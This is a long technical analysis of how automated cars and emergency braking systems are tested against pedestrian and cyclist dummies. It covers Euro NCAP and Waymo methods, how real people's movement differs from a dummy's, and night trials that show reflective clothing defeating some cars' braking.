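The first column supports the team's view that 40 km/h is the limit for this car, and shows that 30 km/h leaves a useful margin. But the second column shows that even 30 km/h can leave the car too little time if a child steps out slightly later and so meets it nearer its edge.

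A speed limit also applies to human drivers, whom the trials did not test. A driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react would hit the child heading for the centre at about 32 km/h if travelling at 40 km/h, and at about 20 km/h if travelling at 30 km/h. The case for a lower limit is therefore at least as strong for human drivers as for the automated car, but it depends on evidence about human reactions and injuries, which can't be inferred from one car's stopping distance.

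The trial better supports a narrower rule for automated cars, that they should slow down next to parked cars. The system can measure the gap to the parked cars and work out how soon it would detect someone stepping out. On a wide street without parked cars, the same calculation would allow a higher speed.

### Four limits and their remedies

From their work at UTAC, Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues list four shortcomings of track tests for predictive systems, which they say overlap:

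- **Limited fidelity.** The dummies move stiffly and in straight lines, one at a time, on an empty track, so they are easy to detect and predict.
- **Limited variability.** Only speeds, timing and overlap change from run to run. Clothing, hair, skin colour, height and background hardly change.
- **Limited behaviours.** A dummy crosses or doesn't cross, and never interacts with other dummies.
- **No real reactions.** A dummy does not respond to the car, so a run cannot show whether a signal such as the green light affects what people do.

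To improve fidelity, they propose randomly varying the dummy's path, using several dummies at once and building more realistic streets. Dummies should also signal their movements as people do, such as by leaning forward before a step. Cyclist dummies should turn their heads, raise an arm, lean and change their pedalling pace. To increase variability, they propose dummies that stop and start or change direction, and a wider range of clothing, hair and skin colours.

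Random variation makes runs harder to compare. If a dummy walks 0.5 km/h faster than planned over the 2.16 seconds of steady walking in Euro NCAP's central nearside test, it ends up 30 cm further across. On a car 1.80 m wide, that moves the impact location from 50% to 67%, which makes the test easier. A laboratory could still use such runs if it recorded the dummy's actual path and compared each car with others that had faced a similar path.

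Euro NCAP's robustness layers now cover some of these proposals, including changed headings, changed speeds and objects near the dummy's path. But none of the main layers has a dummy that stops at the kerb. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues consider such runs necessary for every scene, because a predictive system should also recognise when nobody is going to cross.

Some researchers think the only safe way to study people's real reactions is to put them in a simulated environment, where they meet a virtual vehicle that runs the real software. Researchers can then control the scene and measure each person's response. But participants know the vehicle can't hurt them, so they may take risks that they would avoid on a street.

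### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses track tests mainly to supply and check its simulations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes how the company tested its software before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The programme covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a driver running a red light.

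The set for the two cities contained more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo built many of them by recording sensor data on a closed track, where people acted out the scene at a safe distance. In simulation, engineers then changed the timing or speed of the other road users until the car had to take urgent action. They used dummies when acting out the scene would have been too dangerous, and they simulated the entire scene when using a track was impractical.

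Waymo needed new test scenarios for San Francisco. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common there as in the Phoenix suburbs where it already operated, so it staged a person breaking out of a crowd. It also staged a scooter rider suddenly leaving a crosswalk and a pedestrian jumping from the back of a delivery truck. Euro NCAP's 2026 grid has nothing comparable to the last two.

Waymo compares its system with a model called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), which represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger. It does not require the system to avoid every collision. The model's response time is based on data from human drivers and is shorter when the danger develops faster. For each scenario, Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome for the comparison.

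This benchmark is demanding because no real driver always watches the road or always picks the best manoeuvre. In reconstructions of fatal crashes started by someone else, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo also sets a higher standard for protecting pedestrians and cyclists by assuming a quicker response in those scenarios than in scenarios with vehicles.

The company counts all collisions and, separately, serious ones. A collision with an adult pedestrian or a cyclist counts as serious if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10%. For a child, the threshold is 1.5%. The system has to do at least as well as the model in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios, and across all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios together.

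Because the comparison is by group, the system can pass even if it hits a pedestrian the model would have avoided, as long as it does better elsewhere in the same group. Kusano and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the model's manoeuvre is chosen with hindsight, so no system could beat it in every scenario. That is reasonable for a company deciding whether its software is ready, but a regulator has reason to keep some scenes in which any collision is a failure.

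Under this comparison, a vehicle is also not penalized for collisions that even an attentive driver could not avoid. Euro NCAP's no-contact standard counts any contact as a failure, so a failed run doesn't show whether any driver could have avoided the collision. To avoid filling its test set with scenarios that are too easy or impossible, Waymo's engineers vary the driver model's response time and add scenarios to any group in which a slower response does not produce measurably more collisions.

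### How the track checks the simulation

Before each launch, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with soft dummies and the same software. A specialist sits behind the wheel but lets the car continue even if it is about to hit the dummy. Waymo accepts the simulation if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one. The second condition keeps the simulation from exaggerating how early the car brakes.

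The 70 track runs are a useful but small check on the simulation. Even if none ended in a collision that the simulation had missed, such misses could still occur in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. The selection also favours scenes that can be staged with soft dummies, so the runs provide less evidence about crowds or people jumping from trucks.

Driving on public roads showed that the set was incomplete. The team reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, so the team added new ones. Kusano and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the set already covered most conflicts. It also shows that a fixed list can miss many conflicts even when it contains thousands of scenarios.

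Waymo reports that the system met the standard in both cities but does not publish the number of collisions, so outsiders can't tell by how much. The company has since extended its service to more cities and has long since replaced the software it tested. The larger change is legal, because the UN texts of 2026 require a safety argument that combines simulation, track runs and road driving, which Waymo made by choice in 2022.

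### Why a standard run penalises anticipation

Suppose an automated car approaches an adult walking towards the kerb and slows gently from 40 km/h at 2 m/s². Under Euro NCAP's standard limits, the car may not drop below 40 km/h before it reacts, and the laboratory counts the car as braking only once it slows at more than 3 m/s². On a strict reading, the gentle slowing is therefore an error in the approach, and the crew has to discard the run.

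If the crew makes the car hold 40 km/h until the last moment, they are testing an emergency that the automated driving system would have prevented. The result is still useful because the system may sometimes detect a pedestrian late.

Even in a valid run, Euro NCAP would give the two BRAVE stops the same score, because stopping 3 cm short and stopping 6 m short both count as no contact. A manufacturer therefore earns no extra points for stopping farther from the pedestrian, even though the distance matters to the pedestrian.

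Counting collisions can make the less cautious system look better. Kusano and colleagues found that one software release had more simulated collisions with crossing pedestrians than the release before it, even though it braked earlier and harder. The older release braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian.

The constant-speed formula shows how slowing down can cause a collision. Suppose an adult walking at 5 km/h from the nearside would still be 0.5 m short of the car's path when the car passes. For a car 1.80 m wide, that is an impact location of −28%. If the car slows and arrives half a second later, the adult has walked another 0.69 m and the impact location becomes 11%. Unless the car slows further, it hits a person it would have missed at constant speed.

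Waymo kept the newer behaviour because it was more conservative and the system still met the standard. This seems right, since passing half a metre from a walking person is safe only if that person doesn't speed up.

The European Union's 2022 regulation requires an automated driving system to show "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and cyclists, whether hidden or in plain view, and to drive smoothly enough to reduce the risk before a situation becomes critical. The authority may test this on a track, but the requirement includes no figure for how early or how gently the vehicle should slow.

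### How a protocol could credit anticipation

The laboratory would first have to let the car choose its own speed, up to the road's speed limit. It could then start the dummy when the car reaches a distance that depends on its measured speed. In the nearside adult test with a central impact, the dummy starts 3.60 seconds before the planned impact, when a car at 40 km/h is 40 m away. If the car has already slowed to 30 km/h, the dummy should start when the car is 30 m away. After that, the dummy must keep its speed whatever the car does.

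A car could do well in such a test by driving very slowly past everyone. The protocol would therefore need paired runs that begin identically, with the dummy crossing in one and stopping at the kerb in the other. A car that stops for the first and passes the second slowly has distinguished between them, while stopping for both shows only caution. The dummy would have to give some sign of its intention, such as slowing down or turning its head, because the car would otherwise have no way to predict whether it will cross.

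The score could then include the hardest braking, the smallest gap to the dummy and the time lost. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users*, similarly combine safety, comfort and efficiency. In their simulated crossing, a car at 54 km/h with a sensor range of 20 m hit the pedestrian and scored zero on all three. With a radio warning from a roadside unit, it slowed about a second earlier, avoided the collision and scored 1.00 for safety, 0.59 for comfort and 0.27 for efficiency.

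The simulation shows how to score anticipation but is weak evidence of how much anticipation helps, because He and colleagues assumed a warning that arrived instantly and never failed. The car without the warning also seems to have braked weakly, since at 8 m/s² it would have stopped from 54 km/h in 14 m, less than its sensor range.

The three scores are more useful when a laboratory reports them separately, because in a single total a manufacturer could make up for a smaller gap to the pedestrian with a shorter journey time. A better rule would award points only to cars that avoid the dummy, and extra points for gentle braking only to those that also pass the run in which the dummy stays at the kerb.

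Paired runs would take more track time, since Euro NCAP already checks 45 cells in its crossing scenes and each would need a second run. The laboratory could limit the pairs to scenes in open view, because the test car can do little to predict a pedestrian's movement while a parked car hides the pedestrian. When the pedestrian is hidden, it would be enough to let the test car choose its approach speed and record whether it slows for the parked cars.

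## How real pedestrians and cyclists move differently from dummies

A system that slows down early has to predict what a person will do over the next two or three seconds. On the track, a dummy that has reached its test speed keeps it until the run ends, so software that extends the dummy's present speed and direction will be right every time. Real people may walk at a different steady speed from the dummy, which a laboratory can easily allow for, but they also speed up, slow down, stop and turn, which the dummy in a standard run never does.

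### Steady walking speeds

The adult dummy walks at 5 km/h (1.39 m/s), and most published averages for people are a little lower. *Analysis of the Effect of Human-Machine Co-Driving Vehicle on Pedestrian Crossing Speed* cites studies that found 1.32 m/s for men, 1.27 m/s for women and about 1.08 m/s for older people at signalled crossings. Speeds vary widely between places. *Characterization of Pedestrian Crossing Spatial Violations and Safety Impact Analysis* reports average crossing speeds from 1 to 1.8 m/s at a separate lane for right-turning cars.

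Small differences in speed determine whether a car hits a person. *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024) sorts pedestrians into three groups for a car that does not react: slow ones, whom the car passes in front of, fast ones, whom it passes behind, and those in between, whom it hits. For example, suppose a car 1.80 m wide will arrive in 2.88 seconds, and a person is 4.0 m from its centreline. A person walking at 5 km/h would be hit by the centre of the car's front. The front reaches the person's hip only if the person walks at between 3.9 and 6.1 km/h.

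| Walker | Speed | Impact location |
|---|---|---|
| Adult dummy | 5.0 km/h | 50% |
| Average man | 4.8 km/h | 39% |
| Average woman | 4.6 km/h | 31% |
| Average older person at a signalled crossing | 3.9 km/h | 1% |

This is not a serious fault in the test, because the grid includes runs at 10, 25, 75 and 90%. A slower walker also spends longer in the car's path, which gives the car more time. Fast walkers are the harder case, and they are more common in crashes than in ordinary traffic. In the German crash reconstructions by Petersson and colleagues, pedestrians averaged about 7 km/h, well above every average in the table. Presumably people who hurry across a road leave themselves and drivers less time.

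### How well constant speed predicts people

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that neural networks did not forecast pedestrians' movement much better than a straight line did, contrary to what researchers had expected. The team used video of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses and walking zones, and forecast each person's position for the next 4.8 seconds. Their constant-velocity model uses only the last two recorded positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and assumes that the person keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction.

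At the end of the forecast, this model's average error was 0.83 m, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 m for two specialised neural networks. A model that assumed constant acceleration had an error of 2.11 m, because people don't speed up or slow down for long. Schöller's team also found that networks trained on a single step of a person's past movement forecast as well as those trained on the full record. For people who are already walking, then, present speed and direction contain nearly all the useful information in their past movement.

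Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on the same recordings with five networks, most of them newer. When each network had to give one forecast, none beat the constant-velocity model. After 4.8 seconds, the best network was off by 1.16 m and the constant-velocity model by 1.14 m. The error is larger than in the earlier study, perhaps because Schöller's team also counted people who left the picture before 4.8 seconds had passed.

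The networks did have the lowest error when they could predict 20 paths and the researchers scored only the closest, which for the best network was wrong by 0.39 m. A car cannot use the predictions this way, because it has to decide whether to brake before it is clear which path is right. It could brake whenever any of the 20 paths crossed its own, but it would then stop for many people who were staying on the pavement.

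These results are good news for dummy tests only over short times. If the error grows in proportion to time, Schöller's figure of 0.83 m after 4.8 seconds implies the following:

| Time ahead | Typical error | Share of a 1.80 m wide car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s, the last moment for emergency braking from 40 km/h | 0.12 m | 7% |
| 2.0 s | 0.35 m | 19% |
| 2.8 s, the last moment for gentle braking from 40 km/h | 0.48 m | 27% |
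| 4.8 s | 0.83 m | 46% |

The constant-speed assumption works well for emergency braking, because an error of 12 cm is smaller than the 15 cm by which a valid American test run may miss its planned overlap. For gentle braking, the typical error is larger than the difference between a 50% impact and a 25% one.

Both studies used recordings of people walking among other people, without traffic. A junction might be harder, since people there wait, look and step out. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, trained networks on drone recordings of a junction in Aachen, Germany, where 2,099 pedestrians passed in about four hours. Their best network's predictions were off by 0.49 m after 2.4 seconds. They did not test constant velocity, so it is unclear whether the network was more accurate. Schöller's figure, scaled as above,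 would be about 0.41 m, but for a possibly easier setting.

When the Aachen network also received the time to collision with nearby cars and the position of the crossings, its average final error fell by only 1 cm, but the number of forecasts with an average error of more than a metre along the path fell by a third. Context therefore seems to help little with ordinary walkers and much more with the few who do something unexpected, whose movements a safety system most needs to forecast.

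The constant-velocity assumption fails more clearly over longer times. In *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020), a model that divides a walk into stretches between typical turning points included the right final destination 95% of the time, compared with 39% for constant velocity. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the turning-point model could predict several possible destinations.

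### People who stop and start

Averages hide the cases where the constant-velocity assumption fails completely. Uhlemann and colleagues found that every method they tested, including constant velocity, missed the moment when a standing person started walking or a walking person stopped. These changes are common in traffic but rare in pedestrian zones.

A pedestrian's speed just before reaching the road can be a misleading guide to whether they will cross. In *Research on a Pedestrian Crossing Intention Recognition Model*, people who walked straight across averaged 4.27 km/h before crossing, people who were about to stop averaged 2.22 km/h, and people who had been standing and were about to cross averaged 0.39 km/h. The comparison covers about 15,800 speed readings from far fewer people, since each person supplied several.

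Suppose a car detects someone at the kerb moving at 0.39 km/h. If it assumes that speed stays constant, it will predict that the person moves 0.2 m in the next two seconds. A person who sets off at that moment and accelerates at 1 m/s² up to 5 km/h will cover almost 2.0 m. The prediction is 1.7 m short, which is nearly the width of the car.

Some people hesitate as they approach the road. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Forecasting at Unsignalized Intersections Using Naturalistic Trajectories* describes two people who slowed to below 0.1 m/s and then crossed. For one of them, the forecasting software switched to predicting that the person would stay on the pavement for about 12 video frames before it changed back.

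### A pause of half a second

A laboratory plans a run in which an adult walks from the nearside and meets the centre of a car 1.80 m wide. A real person following the same plan might stop dead for half a second and then walk on at 5 km/h.

In half a second the person would have covered 0.69 m, which is 39% of the car's width. The planned 50% impact therefore moves to 11%, with the hip 20 cm inside the car's nearside edge. An impact planned at 75% moves to 36%, and one planned at 25% becomes a miss at −14%.

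When a pedestrian pauses, the car's forecast during the pause is a bigger problem than the change in the impact point. If the person stops 1.2 seconds before the planned impact, with the hip 77 cm outside the path of a car travelling at 40 km/h, a constant-velocity forecast predicts that they will stay beside the path and that there will be no collision. When the person sets off again, 0.7 seconds remain. To stop in time at 8 m/s², the car has to start braking at least 0.69 seconds before impact, so it has to react almost instantly. In the standard 10% test, the dummy arrives at nearly the same point, but it walks steadily for 1.64 seconds first.

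Real people also need time to regain their speed. The dummy takes 1.44 seconds and 1.0 m to reach 5 km/h from a standstill. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) limit simulated pedestrians to a similar acceleration of 1 m/s² in *AETHER*, a driving simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. They set the details of the start from recorded movements. On other recordings, the simulated start-up times differed from the real ones by an average of 0.34 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds for a model in which people reached full speed at once.

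With a gradual start like the dummy's, the half-second pause puts the person another 1.0 m behind. The hip is then at −44%, or 79 cm outside the path, when the car arrives, so a car that never reacts drives past. But if the car has slowed and arrives about 0.6 seconds late, the person has just reached its path. A short hesitation can therefore prevent a planned collision or cause one that would otherwise have been a miss, depending on what the car does in the meantime.

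### Cyclists

There is much less evidence about how cyclists behave when a car approaches. Li and colleagues used nuScenes, a public set of recordings from instrumented cars, but could not fit a model because it contained too few cyclists deciding whether to cross. They assumed the values for cyclists instead. The calculations below use these values, which are plausible but not measured.

A cyclist who notices the danger can brake quite late and still avoid a collision. At 15 km/h, a cyclist who brakes comfortably, at 1.5 m/s², stops in 5.8 m. If the braking starts two seconds before a planned central impact, the front tyre stops about 0.6 m short of the car's path. A cyclist who brakes hard, at 4.5 m/s², can wait until about 0.9 seconds before the planned impact.

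A car at 60 km/h has to start braking 1.04 seconds before impact, when the cyclist could still stop. A car at 40 km/h can wait until 0.69 seconds before impact, by which point the cyclist couldn't keep the front wheel out of the car's path even by braking hard. The faster car will therefore sometimes brake for cyclists who were about to stop. The dummy cyclist always rides on, so a track test never penalises the car for braking unnecessarily.

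Cyclists also have to lean inwards when they turn. The tangent of the lean angle is the speed squared divided by the product of the curve's radius and gravitational acceleration, so a cyclist riding at 15 km/h on a curve with a radius of 10 m leans by 10 degrees. The CATS specification limits the dummy's sideways sway to 5 degrees, which makes sense for a dummy that rides straight, because wobbling would change its radar echo. But a crew cannot expect the same dummy to look like a turning cyclist when they send it round a curve.

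### Looking, reacting and moving in groups

Pedestrians usually look at the traffic before crossing a road and adjust to what they see. According to *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap*, the decision to cross depends mainly on whether the oncoming car could still stop. A slow car nearby may seem safer than a fast one further away.

Li and colleagues measured the effect using 1,138 occasions in the nuScenes recordings when a pedestrian stepped onto the road. In their fitted model, each extra second before the next car arrives makes a person near the kerb about 22% more likely to step out at any given moment. A marked crossing raises that likelihood by 86%, and each second of waiting by about 10%.

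Their recordings include 92 half-second observations in which a car was less than two seconds away, and the person did not step out in any of them. The dummy steps out in every nearside run. If the kerb is 1 m from the side of the car, the adult dummy leaves it 1.4 seconds before a central impact. This does not make the test unrealistic, since a crash usually requires somebody to misjudge the gap or fail to look, but the dummy represents only the rare pedestrian who makes that mistake. Most pedestrians wait, and an automated vehicle must handle them well too, but a crossing run does not test this.

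The dummy also does not react once it is in the road. A real person who sees the car at the last moment may run, freeze or step back. A person who speeds up from 5 to 8 km/h one second before a planned central impact gets 0.83 m further, which moves the impact from 50% to 96%, so a car that brakes only a little will miss. Freezing in front of the car does not make a miss easier in this way. A dummy that does not react is the right choice for testing emergency braking, because the result then depends only on the car.

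Schöller and colleagues gave their forecasting networks the true future paths of each person's 12 nearest neighbours, which no car could know, and the forecasts did not improve. People in a walking zone evidently have little effect on each other's paths over 4.8 seconds. The recordings could not show what happens at a kerb, where one person who steps out may well draw others along. People in a group also hide one another from the car's sensors, a problem that does not arise with a single dummy on an empty track.

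### Dummies that move their heads and bodies

Some dummies can signal their next movement. The dummy in the BRAVE trials turned its face towards the car before it crossed. The EU project PROSPECT worked on pedestrian and cyclist dummies with turning heads and movable torsos. AB Dynamics offers a moving neck and moving shoulders as options on its adult dummy.

Such movements improve a test only if they mean the same thing as they do on a street. Li and colleagues found that in 93% of cases where people facing away from the road set off to cross, they began to move before they had finished turning. A dummy that turned on the spot and then left would train a car's software on a sequence that people rarely follow.

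Some cyclists hold out an arm or glance back before moving out, but many do not. If the dummy always signalled, software could pass the test by relying on the signal. A useful programme would include runs with a signal but no turn, and runs with a turn but no signal, in roughly the proportions found in traffic. Until someone has measured those proportions, a simple dummy that never signals is arguably the safer choice for a rating, because a car cannot earn points by relying on the signal.

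### What the 2026 robustness layers add

Euro NCAP's robustness layers can change the target's speed, change the angle of its path or move its starting point closer. This improves the tests, because software that assumes every adult walks at 5 km/h will now misjudge some runs. But the dummy still moves in a straight line at a constant speed, so a car can pass all these runs by measuring the dummy's current velocity accurately and assuming it won't change.

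Moving the dummy's starting point nearer comes closest to testing a person who has just set off. In a run planned for 25% overlap, the dummy then reaches walking speed 1.12 seconds before impact. A car at 40 km/h has to brake 0.69 seconds before impact, so it has only 0.43 seconds to observe steady walking. To use a longer observation, it has to take the dummy's acceleration into account.

Version 1.2 of the protocol includes a layer for target acceleration, but it does not apply to any of the ten pedestrian and cyclist scenes. It applies only where a car or motorcycle ahead of the test car brakes. Dummies differ most from real people when the pedestrian or cyclist is moving along the road ahead of the car. In those scenes, Euro NCAP also rules out changes of speed, heading and starting point, so the target does the same thing in every run.

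Adding acceleration to the crossing-pedestrian tests would not require a new dummy. For the dummy to pause for half a second, walk on and still be hit centrally, the laboratory would start it about 1.2 seconds earlier, allowing 0.5 seconds for the pause and 0.72 for regaining speed. The tests would also need new tolerances for the pause, because the 0.2 km/h tolerance on the dummy's speed applies only to steady walking.

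Such a layer could make the dummy's movement harder to repeat, so two laboratories might disagree about the same car. That is a fair concern for a full grid of runs, but it seems a weak reason not to include even one pause, since the platforms already have to start each dummy from a standstill precisely enough to meet a car within a few centimetres.

### Scripted and modelled crossings in simulation

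If people's reactions strongly affected test results, cars should do noticeably better or worse against lifelike road users than against scripted ones. Li and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind in the AETHER simulator. They put four research driving systems through crossings in which a pedestrian at 5 km/h or a rider at 14 km/h entered the car's lane when the car was between 0.5 and 6 seconds away. They ran the crossings once with scripted road users, who move much as a dummy does, and once with modelled ones, who can hurry, hesitate, brake or turn back.

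| Road user | Scripted: share of runs with a collision | Modelled: share of runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Riders | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Li and colleagues call the rates similar and conclude that the differences between the four driving systems do not come from their model of road users. This conclusion is sound, because the driving system mattered far more than the road user's behavior. Three of the systems collided only when the person entered the lane at one of the two shortest distances, while the fourth, VAD, still hit half of those who entered two seconds ahead.

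The table is weak evidence for the broader claim that scripted crossings are as good as lifelike ones. Each system drove in only one to four street scenes. If the rates pool all the runs, they amount to about 19 collisions against 23 in 117 pedestrian runs, and 15 against 8 in 108 rider runs. The riders' rate halved, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight if all the runs were independent. Runs in the same few streets are not independent, so chance could produce such a gap more often than that.

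The set-up also left out much of what makes people different from dummies. Every road user entered the lane at a set moment, so the modelled pedestrians could not choose to wait, although nearly all the recorded pedestrians waited when a car was close. In separate trials, the modelled pedestrians chose when to step out. They collided with the car only when it held a constant speed and never reacted, and then in 5% of runs. When the car gave way, they stepped out earlier in 92% of cases. The scripted walker never stepped out earlier, and it also set off in response to a car on a parallel road.

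Reactions had a much larger effect when the other road users were vehicles. Li and colleagues tested the same driving systems in replayed traffic, where the other cars kept to their recorded movements whatever happened. In 195 of 656 runs, the car under test had a collision that was not its fault, nearly always because a replayed car hit it from behind. When the following cars could brake, the number fell to 9. The equivalent error is harder to see with a crossing dummy, because the dummy and the car meet only once, in an encounter the laboratory has planned.

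The lower collision rate for riders deserves the most caution. The modelled pedestrians follow rules fitted to recorded crossings, but the researchers chose the values that determine how riders yield, stop and brake. A rider programmed to brake for cars will collide less often than one who keeps going, so the lower rate may result only from the researchers' assumptions.

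## Differences in appearance and lighting, and what crash records show

A standard dummy differs from real people in appearance as well as movement. It wears the same plain clothes in every run, usually the black shirt and blue trousers that the ISO standard prefers. When researchers changed the clothes or the lighting, some cars that had braked for the standard dummy no longer reacted to it.

### Reflective clothing and street lighting

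The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body paid for by American insurers, tested three small SUVs from model year 2023 at night. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, describe how each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult dummy crossed from one side or the other towards the 25% point of the car's width. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

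- black clothes
- white clothes
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers to recognise a walking person.

The crew tested the cars at the crosswalk with no street lighting, with an average of 10 lux, and with an average of 20 lux, the level that American road authorities recommend. They made up to three runs in each condition, and the cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs.

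| Car | Runs | Share of runs with a hit | Average loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

The Subaru stopped in every run but one, so the task was within reach of a family car on sale at the time. The Honda never slowed for the reflective jacket or the strips, whatever the lighting. With low beams and no street lighting, it didn't slow for black clothes either, although with high beams it lost 40% of its speed. The Mazda's results depended on both clothing and lighting:

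| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| White | About 34% | About 34% | About 34% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are average speed reductions with low beams. The jacket improved the Mazda's braking on an unlit road but worsened it at 20 lux, where the car lost 84% of its speed for a dummy in plain black. A pedestrian therefore cannot know whether reflective clothing will help an approaching car brake.

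Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate pieces rather than as one human shape. All three cars used cameras and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that ignored the strips had radar.

Each figure in the Mazda table is based on at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The result for the strips is firmer, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them in any combination of lighting and crossing direction. But three models are too few to show how common the problem is across all cars.

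### Night tests by the American Automobile Association

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent cloth, which might keep the human outline visible. Kidd and Spivey left that question open, and the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, tested it later in 2025 in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*. AAA drove each of four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed at 5 km/h to meet the centre of the car's front. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting.

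AAA ran the same night test in 2019 with earlier versions of the same models. The cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs, and none warned the driver or braked. In 2025, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs.

| Car | Runs without a hit | Impact speeds in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry, 2025 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Tesla Model 3, 2025 | 4 of 5 | 14 km/h |
| Honda Accord, 2024 | 2 of 5 | 18, 40 and 40 km/h |
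| Chevrolet Malibu, 2025 | 1 of 5 | 11, 21, 35 and 39 km/h |

In two runs, the Malibu began to brake at almost the same distance from the dummy, 8.8 and 8.9 m, but it stopped 1.2 m short in one and hit the dummy at 35 km/h in the other. Its hardest braking in the failed run, 0.69 g, would almost have stopped the car if sustained, so the car must have braked only briefly. A small difference in approach is unlikely to explain such different results, although AAA allowed the cars to be 0.3 m off their line, six times Euro NCAP's tolerance.

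The Tesla's score depends partly on AAA's procedure. The warning came on average 25.5 m from the dummy, and the test driver had to release the accelerator within half a second of it. When automatic braking began, the car was about 3 m from the dummy with a TTC of about 0.4 seconds, which means it had already slowed to roughly 30 km/h, presumably because the driver had released the pedal. If a distracted driver kept a foot on the pedal, the car would not slow this way before automatic braking began.

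AAA then dressed the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met the American standard for road workers' clothing. By day, no car performed worse with the dummy in these clothes. At night, the Accord hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs, without warning or braking. The Camry still braked about 13 m from the dummy, and at least one of the other two cars avoided it more often than it had without the reflective clothing.

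The Accord result is suggestive but not conclusive on its own. The car reacted in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes and in none of the other five. If clothing made no difference, all three reactions would fall in the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in 12. The IIHS trials strengthen the result, because another Honda model did not react to a dummy in reflective clothing at night on a different track.

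Reflective clothing matters most for people whose jobs put them on the road, such as road workers and ambulance crews. They wear it so that drivers can see them, but on some cars it seems to stop automatic emergency braking from working.

### People the trials left out

IIHS and AAA used only the adult dummy in these trials, so the results don't cover children, wheelchair users or people on e-scooters. Neither varied the dummy's skin colour. Euro NCAP's child dummy represents a child of six or seven, so its tests don't cover toddlers either.

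Researchers can compare such groups more easily by running detection software on labelled photographs, without a car. This measures how often the software misses a person in a photograph, not how often a car would fail to brake. Suppose the software misses people in 10% of pictures of one group and 20% of pictures of another, and each miss is independent of the others. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the software would miss someone in five successive pictures, which last a sixth of a second, about once in 100,000 tries for the first group and 32 times in 100,000 for the second. Such delays are short and very rare for both groups, so the difference would hardly affect braking.

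The same gap could be deadly if the misses were not random. The Accord failed to react to the fluorescent clothes in every night run, which suggests that some combinations of clothing and light make the software fail throughout the approach. A system that persistently missed people in wheelchairs, for example, might still have a respectable average over many photographs while giving those people no protection. Only a braking test with a suitable target would show whether a car on sale misses people randomly or persistently.

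Crash records do not yet fill this gap. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* combines pedestrians, cyclists, people on scooters and wheelchair users in one figure. Most people in such a group are pedestrians and cyclists, so the systems could fail for every wheelchair user without noticeably changing the figure.

### What manufacturers submit to Euro NCAP

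*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Euro NCAP researchers Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes trials on four cars with a dummy running from the farside. The changes to the standard scene included a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress, legs that stayed still, two pedestrians together, a speed bump and traffic cones. Changes to the target's speed, heading or starting point worsened results more often than changes to its appearance or surroundings. But some cars that scored well in the standard scene braked much less after a minor change, such as cones beside the car's path.

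The 2026 rating nevertheless relies on the manufacturer's field data from real driving for the robustness layers covering appearance, type of target, bad weather and low sun. The protocol gives one example of a different type of target, a standing scooter in place of the bicycle, and none for pedestrians.

In a submission under Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026), the manufacturer describes its sensors and test methods, the distance driven, and the shares driven at night, on wet roads and on snow. It can also report how often the system detects a relevant person and how often it brakes unnecessarily. For each layer and type of road user, the manufacturer supplies at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds showing the system correctly classifying the person. It also declares that the car's avoidance strategy is the same as in the standard tests.

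Few of these requirements are strict. Manufacturers may leave fields blank if the figures are unavailable or commercially sensitive, and Euro NCAP sets no minimum detection rate. It accepts some loss of performance, as long as the function does not become completely unavailable and the manufacturer explains the loss. Its stated aim is to judge whether the manufacturer made reasonable efforts to validate its system.

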